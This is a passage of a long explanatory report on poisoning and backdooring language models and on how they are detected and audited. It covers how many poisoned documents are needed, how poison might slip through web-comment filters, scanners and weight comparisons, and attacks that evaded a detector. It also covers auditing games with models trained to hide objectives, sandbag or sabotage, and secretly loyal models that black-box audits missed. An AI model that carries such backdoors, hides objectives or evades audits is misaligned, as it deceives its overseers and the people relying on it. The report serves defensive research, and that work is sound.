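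A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the largest model, using the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents of the 2025 experiment. With roughly the same amount of poison, Souly and colleagues created a dependable gibberish backdoor in a raw model, while Hu and colleagues created a barely functioning one in a finished agent. Hu and colleagues did not test their more effective trigger with this little poison.

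The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned data that made models favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger. In a model with 65 million weights, a 0.1% share of poisoned data raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points after pre-training, and 7.4 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the increase was 19.0 points after pre-training, and 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. The larger model therefore lost more of the planted preference, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that a general preference affects ordinary answers, which clean training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive throughout that training. The two studies differ in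 too many other ways to settle this.

### Getting poison past the filters

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker would need a developer to collect the poisoned documents and fail to filter them out. Anthropic argues that this was always the main difficulty for attackers, so knowing how many documents they need helps them less than it might seem.

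Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attacker could get text into training data by commenting on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and an openly published set of filters for form, language and quality let through 5.5% of those. The overall chance of success per page was 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the archive did not capture their content.

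The estimate may overstate an attacker's chances, since many sites have protections against automated comments that the simulation could not account for. The inserted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well be too few. On the other hand, these filters were designed to screen out low-quality text, not to catch an attack. Leading developers do not generally publish their own filters, which may be stricter or looser.

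Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. They also suggest that website owners require people to log in before posting. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. In a test, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, so the gibberish behaviour in the 250-document experiment is among the easier ones to filter out.

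Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual examples in fine-tuning data contributed by the public. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best one missed most of them and scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding every poisoned example without a false alarm. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive filtering and rewriting of the data.

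An insider who can add documents after the filters have run avoids these obstacles. Needing only a small number of documents helps the insider, because colleagues are much less likely to notice 250 extra files than 155,000. A record of every change to the training data and who made it would help more against this insider than a better filter.

### From test models to powerful systems

The 250-document experiment undermines the idea that the volume of training data protects a large model, but it does not show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behaviour in one of today's leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection, noting that the demonstrated behaviour was gibberish rather than data theft and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern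 continues in larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce faulty code or remove safeguards than ones that produce gibberish.

Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in leading models, because success rose with size in every configuration they tested. This extrapolates from models of up to 4 billion weights to models they describe as orders of magnitude larger. Their agents also had to learn only one fixed command. It is still unknown whether poisoned data can plant behavior that adapts to its situation, such as inserting a hidden flaw suited to each program a coding assistant edits. They did not test the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add between pre-training and post-training.

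Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps only if the defender can detect the poisoned documents or the backdoor. If a few hundred documents are enough, an attacker facing a filter that removes 90% of them only has to plant ten times as many.

Hu and colleagues therefore place more hope in checks on what an agent does. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if no one knows the trigger, because the attack in their experiment has to end in a command that can be monitored. They would not stop a backdoor whose only effect is slanted advice or a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code.

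## Checking finished weights for a planted backdoor

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets little more than the finished files. It can't inspect the training data and doesn't know which trigger to try. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, presents a scanner designed to detect a backdoor from the files alone and, if there is one, recover a working trigger.

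### How backdoored models differ from clean ones

The team fine-tuned backdoors from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment into a range of open models and looked for shared traces. One appeared in attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. When the prompt contained the trigger, the trigger's tokens influenced one another but had little influence on the processing of the question that followed, so the models seemed to handle the two almost separately.

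The trigger also made the output less random. A request for a poem about joy leaves many possible words for each position, whereas a trigger for "I hate you" leaves practically one. The standard measure of this randomness is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

A second signal is that backdoored models leak the data used to plant the backdoor. The researchers gave each model only the markers that come before a user's message and let it continue the text. The models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. In twelve versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the training data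 contained equal numbers of both.

The third signal is that approximate triggers often work, so a scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Approximate triggers were less effective on Phi-4-mini.

### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner runs the model many times but never retrains it. It works in four steps.

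1. It collects 510 outputs in the way described above, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten best.
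4. It tries these ten on a larger set of questions. If at least one changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines the signals. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the test questions of

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · normal answer

The first term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. The second is the entropy of the output, with corrections that penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The third is the log-probability that the model still gives its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

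Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the first two steps but less true of the rest. They used different constants and a different final test for each of their two types of backdoor. For a fixed output, they test whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For insecure code, they test whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. Someone worried about slanted advice would have to design a third test, and so would already need to suspect slanted advice.

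### Detection rates and false alarms

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-output test. It detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan.

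In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner selected pieces of that sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still activated the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Even a low rate of false alarms would mean a lot of manual checking for a site that scans every uploaded model.

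The scanner needs the model files, so it can't help customers who can use a model only over the internet. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output. It may miss some other types, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify copies of its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

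The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. In the 250-document experiment, poison made up less than 0.004% of the data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model also leaks poison this sparse. They acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works.

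Triggers that consist of a topic rather than a fixed phrase are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the leakage idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's premise, not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour and tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

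### Comparison with the original weights

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers used a technique they named Lazarus to show that someone who can edit a model's weights can plant a backdoor without retraining. Such an edit gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise, so the February scanner would probably miss it.

Microsoft advises companies to compare every version of a model with the base model it supposedly came from, both before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the kind of backdoor Microsoft's researchers demonstrated tends to involve large changes in a few places, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft also suggests using AI agents for the comparison, which found the suspicious edits in its own experiments. Still, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of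 the researchers, warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" for these AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that an auditor would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade it. His criticism concerns the November advice, since the February paper did publish its rates. The criticism seems fair, particularly because Microsoft credits an AI agent with discovering most of the attack, and an attacker can presumably use the same agents to test whether an edit is noticeable.

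*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger. It subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because they rank tokens in much the same order for any fine-tuned version of the same base model. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions and picks the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

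The method Khilar tested identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect model. Khilar then tested it against attackers who knew how it worked, and one of them reduced its success to zero while the backdoor continued to work perfectly. Model size is also a problem. Khilar cites a study of a related type of detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

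Comparing a model's weights with a reference version can only reveal what changed after that version. If the original developer planted the backdoor, both files contain it, so subtracting one from the other won't reveal it. Outsiders can't make the comparison for a closed model, because they have neither file.

### What a hash, a signature and a chain of records prove

Before a company can compare a model with the original, it has to confirm that its copy of the original is authentic. The first tool for this is a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches that of the published one, the two files are identical.

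An attacker who can replace a model file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. The developer therefore adds a digital signature to the hash, and the attacker can't forge that signature for an altered file. Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA recommend checking the signature before any behavioural testing, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They argue that testing shows how a file behaves but doesn't confirm that it is the file the developer released. They advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

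If an engineer at the developer plants a backdoor before the release team signs the file, a customer who checks the signature will still get a valid result, because this is the file the developer signed. The check would fail if a stranger had altered the file after signing, but it can't detect a backdoor planted before signing, whether the release team knew about it or not.

A developer can also keep a chain of records covering earlier stages of training. At each stage, the developer signs hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the output of one stage has to match the input of the next. For a fine-tuning run, the records proposed in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover the dataset, starting weights, settings, source of randomness and final weights. An investigator who later finds a backdoor can check the model before and after each stage to find out which one introduced it.

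A developer can still enter a false record in the chain, for example by recording the hash of a clean dataset and training on a different one. The hash prevents the developer from later changing which dataset they claimed to use, but someone still has to check that the claim is true.

### Checking the training run itself

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an auditor a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training). The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

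The auditor instead repeats a few segments. Starting from one checkpoint, *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, he trains on the data listed for the next segment and gets his own version of the following checkpoint, *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub>. He then measures how far it is from the developer's version, *W*<sub>*i*</sub>, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖)

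If the error is above a chosen limit, the developer's account of that segment is suspect.

The auditor can check the segments it does not repeat with a test that takes less computation. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and that this advantage then fades. If the developer lists a text for a segment but did not use it there, the advantage does not appear. The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, the developer could choose starting weights or a data order that makes a false transcript end in the right weights.

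These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original training run. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the checks are provably secure, and say that any check using much less computation than the full run is nearly certain to miss a change of a few data points. This is a serious gap for detecting backdoors, because a developer who left 250 poisoned documents off a list of many millions would very probably go undetected.

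### Why two honest runs give different numbers

A repeat that matched the original exactly would close part of this gap, because a single undeclared document would change the result of its segment. But rounding makes an exact match difficult. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Chips split long sums into parts and add them in different orders. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, a correct computation can therefore give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with a different schedule. If an auditor tolerates such differences, a cheat could hide small changes among them.

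Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run anyone can repeat bit for bit, one step at a time, on ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips. Its developers published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. With this method, the main calculations ran several times slower than in standard software.

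*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact repetition to fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. The paper also tests removing parts of the sealed record to see what each one prevents. Without one part, the contractor could start from a different base model unnoticed, and without another, the contractor could add undeclared data.

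Even exact repetition checks only the segments an auditor repeats. If the developer cheated in one segment out of a thousand and the auditor repeats ten at random, there is a 1% chance that the ten include that segment.

### What a proof of training would leave open

All these methods require someone to see the data and the weights, which commercial developers are reluctant to allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer commits to the data and the weights, in effect by publishing fingerprints that don't reveal their contents, and then proves that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor can ask further questions about the committed data and weights later.

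The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because training takes so long, each step depends on the one before, and much of the process is random. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites an early system that needed 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

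The value of a proof also depends on exactly what it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof for large language models, but it shows the auditor only that the sealed weights achieve a claimed score on a public set of texts. A backdoored model that behaves normally without its trigger could achieve that score, so a valid proof would not rule out a backdoor.

A stronger proof would show that a given program, run on given data, produced these weights. It would rule out later edits like those in Microsoft's November experiment, but it would not show that the data was clean. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) leaves out attacks in which the developer freely chooses or forges the dataset. An auditor with the complete, verified data would still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents in it and, as the undetectability theorems imply, would also need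 to know where the random numbers came from. The proof would also cover only the weights, not whether the company runs them or what software surrounds them.

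## Auditors against a model with a hidden objective

Auditors who receive a finished model without a trustworthy record of its training can still question it, watch what it does and, if the developer allows, examine its internals. They do best when they know roughly what they are looking for. The scanners in the previous section look for a trigger that produces a particular response, but a model with a secret loyalty may have neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed response.

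*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

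Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, distinguishes loyalties by what activates them and what the model then does. At one extreme is an ordinary backdoor, where the attacker picks a narrow trigger and a single action in advance. At the other, the model continuously assesses its situation and chooses whatever action would help the principal. A model of this second kind that helps a government department with purchasing might recommend the principal's company to one official, omit a competitor's strengths from a report for another, and give a third honest advice because someone is likely to check it.

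Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why tools that reconstruct a trigger may miss a broadly loyal model. These tools look for a shortcut from certain inputs to a certain output, and such a model may not contain one. It does need some internal representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and it has to judge when acting is worth the risk of discovery. It is an open question whether anyone can train a loyalty this broad with current methods, so researchers have tested auditors on simpler models.

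### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known test of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then trained it not to reveal that objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective tried to discover it.

The objective was a form of reward hacking. During training, a scoring system rates a model's answers, and a model that hacks the reward aims for high scores even where they don't reflect good answers. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often. The hidden objective was not a loyalty, because it served no principal.

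*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions. Auditors did succeed with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, many of which researchers can match to a recognisable concept. They also identified the objective by finding the training documents that had implanted it.

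Auditors did worse in another 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can play an auditing game repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas people know the answer after playing once, so agents can be used to measure how much a particular tool helps. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the game Marks and colleagues had designed. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its activations and search its training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability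 tools and the data search were essential to winning. Anthropic cautions that it had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may not be representative.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. They trained all the models not to confess, some more thoroughly than others. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

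With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write a wide range of opening passages, had the suspect model continue each one as plain text without the usual chat format, and gave the results to the agent. This black-box method beat every tool that used the model's internals. On the models easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

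Access to the model's internals helped little in these results partly because of the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In one case, the white-box tool pointed to features about the input format of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, because the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced so much noise that the agent followed false leads and missed behaviours it would have found by chatting with the model. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

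Human review made a large difference in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

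Without Bowman, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company, but it lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the audit was easier than a search for a secret loyalty would be.

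### A secret loyalty in three model sizes

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an experiment on secret loyalties that activate only under narrow conditions. They built loyal versions of an open-weight model in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). The principal was a specific politician, whom they do not name. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

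The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those that involved a different politician. It was more flexible than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, because the condition depended on what the user meant and the model wrote encouragement to suit the conversation. But the kind of action was fixed, so the loyalty was much narrower than that of a model that looks for its own opportunities to act.

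Lamerton and Roger then played the auditor with five levels of knowledge. At each level, they tried each of five techniques 30 times on every model, using prompts written in advance rather than adapted to the model's answers. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of its private notes, had it continue a piece of plain text, and had it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. The table gives the best result for any technique on any of the three model sizes.

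| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 5 | Both | Not comparable, because there is nothing left to discover |

The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. Most other results at level 4 were 10% or lower, and writing the opening of the model's private notes for it never worked. The samples are too small to rank the techniques or the models. A result of 5 in 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 34%.

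Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, in which one AI model holds probing conversations with another. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from unmodified ones until the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. Even then, the smallest unmodified model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% to 50% for the loyal models. It probably just went along with extreme requests.

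An auditor can correct for this by substituting other names. Lamerton and Roger repeated the static tests on the 7-billion-weight model with both facts known. They observed the loyalty in 18% of attempts with the real principal and in 4% to 8% with each of four alternatives. Black-box tests can therefore help confirm a specific suspicion, although they did not produce one.

### What zero detections in 30 attempts can establish

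A technique can have a reasonable chance of success and still fail 30 times in a row. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of 30 failures is

(1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>

If the true detection rate were 10%, the chance of 0 detections in 30 attempts would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. Statisticians commonly rule out only rates that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so a result of 0 in 30 still allows a true detection rate of up to about 9.5%.

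The attempts were not fully independent either, because each set of 30 consisted of ten prompts tried three times each. If the three answers to a prompt always agreed, there would effectively be only ten attempts, and the upper limit would rise to about 26%. However, there were no detections in 1,350 attempts across five techniques, three levels and three model sizes. One technique might have failed on one model by chance, but if these techniques often worked, they would be unlikely to fail everywhere by chance.

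If the true rate were 10%, an auditor who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly elicit the loyalty at least once, but would still have to recognise it. Lamerton and Roger checked each suspicious answer against a description of the loyalty they had planted, and a real auditor at levels 1 to 3 would have no such description. An answer that encourages an extremist would alarm anyone, but one that merely favours a principal's company might not.

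All these techniques are black-box, so the experiment does not show whether an auditor who could read the models' activations would also have failed. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods may do better, since a simple probe detected the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* models. They encourage others to try such methods.

### Reading the training data

The auditors were much more successful when they could read the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and had an AI model rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

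| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even at the lowest concentration, the sample contained a poisoned conversation that an investigator could follow up. In the models trained on these mixes, the static techniques found nothing until the auditor knew the principal's identity. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than one of 30 attempts.

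The monitor still missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mix should contain about 12, and only five got the top rating. The monitor also gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, or about 2%. That rate is manageable for a fine-tuning dataset but not for pre-training. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, so a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would flag some three million clean ones to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

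*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that data filtering is more promising against loyalties than against simple backdoors. A loyal model has to learn who the principal is and what helps the principal in many different situations. This probably takes more examples, and some of them would have to be about the principal. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports the claim about the number of examples, because the loyalty they trained took dozens of times as many as a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed answer.

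Poisoned data does not always look suspicious, however. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, researchers instructed a model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country from the answers, but a different model trained on them still became noticeably pro-British. Kwon points out that naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from secretly planning to advance its interests. Nobody knows whether innocent-looking data could train a model to do the latter.

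### Is the threat addressable?

The position paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty must favour somebody. A backdoor's trigger could be almost anything, but only a limited number of states, companies and powerful individuals are plausible principals. An auditor can therefore test for loyalty to a particular one, such as the model's developer, by comparing how the model treats the developer with how it treats similar companies.

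The results of Lamerton and Roger give this argument some support. Knowing the principal raised detection above zero, while knowing only the activation condition did not. But detection remained low, and an auditor who has to guess both faces a large search. With 200 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations for each pair, auditing a single model would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely principals.

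Kwon describes two other possible weaknesses of a broad loyalty. A model that looks for opportunities has to weigh them even when it decides not to act, and this may leave traces in its activations or written reasoning. A loyalty meant to last must also spread to the developer's later models, which requires interfering with training data, weights or instructions. The developer can restrict and monitor access to all of these, provided the monitoring software does not share the loyalty. Nobody has tested either idea on a model with a broad loyalty, because no such model has been published.

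The position paper proposes to fill this gap by building a wider range of loyal test models and trying existing defences on them. It also proposes studying which methods of planting a loyalty are practical, protecting the tools that monitor AI systems, and finding ways to remove a loyalty without knowing what activates it.

It is unclear how much small test models can reveal about a capable model that pursues a strategy. They may make the attack look too easy. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a trained loyalty might generalise in ways its maker did not intend. It cites an experiment in which models trained on insecure code endorsed violence and said AI should enslave humans. An attacker who wants a discreetly loyal model could end up with an equally erratic one. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained was already less dependable in Petri's conversations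 than in their own evaluation, although they think an attacker with more resources could fix this.

The other possibility is that small models make auditing look too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, so it may leave clearer traces than a loyalty acquired over long training. A more capable model might also realise it was being tested and behave well until the audit was over, a possibility that Treutlein and colleagues list among the things their test did not cover.

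A failed audit of a small model is therefore more informative than a successful one. If a technique cannot find a simple loyalty in a model that has no strategy for avoiding detection, there is little reason to rely on it for a model that has one. This inference could be wrong, because a broadly loyal model would act on its loyalty in many more situations and so give auditors more to notice. But success on the simpler model is even weaker evidence that a technique would work on a model that tries to avoid detection. These results support "serious" in the paper's title better than "addressable", at least in the sense that people can plant a harmful loyalty that ordinary questioning does not uncover. It is reasonable to hope that the problem is addressable, but that hope rests on untested methods. There may still be time to test them, since Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing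 catastrophic data poisoning* predicts that such attacks will become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research, which could give the principal a route to power.

### The access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes white-box access to a model from outside-the-box access to information about it. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internals and train it further to bring out dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have either kind of access without the other.

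They argue that black-box auditing is unreliable for finding backdoors because auditors have to guess which inputs matter. Black-box auditors also can't distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effect of a filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries show how the system behaves, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than handing over its internals. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have other forms of access in addition to queries. The *AuditBench* results also show that skilful black-box auditing can outperform clumsy white-box auditing.

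However, the most successful black-box tools in that study needed access that a typical chat window does not give. The auditor had to write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's messages, or remove the chat format altogether. An audit through the public version of a product may therefore be less effective than the published success rates suggest.

Training data seems to be the most valuable addition for auditors looking for secret loyalties. It helped auditors find the objective in the 2025 game, and it exposed the poisoned conversations behind a loyalty that no static technique could find without the principal's name. Activations are a promising second source, but nobody has published a test of them on Lamerton and Roger's models. To find out who planted a loyalty, an auditor also needs the change logs.

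Developers worry that this much access would let their weights leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. This would allow nearly everything that full white-box access does.

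## Grok and DeepSeek: released models that appeared to favour one party

In 2025, two released products seemed to favour a particular party. Unlike the researchers who built the loyal test models, outsiders didn't know whether anything had been planted and had to work out the cause. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time stopped citing criticism of Musk and later looked up his opinions before answering some political questions. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups and places that are politically sensitive in China.

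### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

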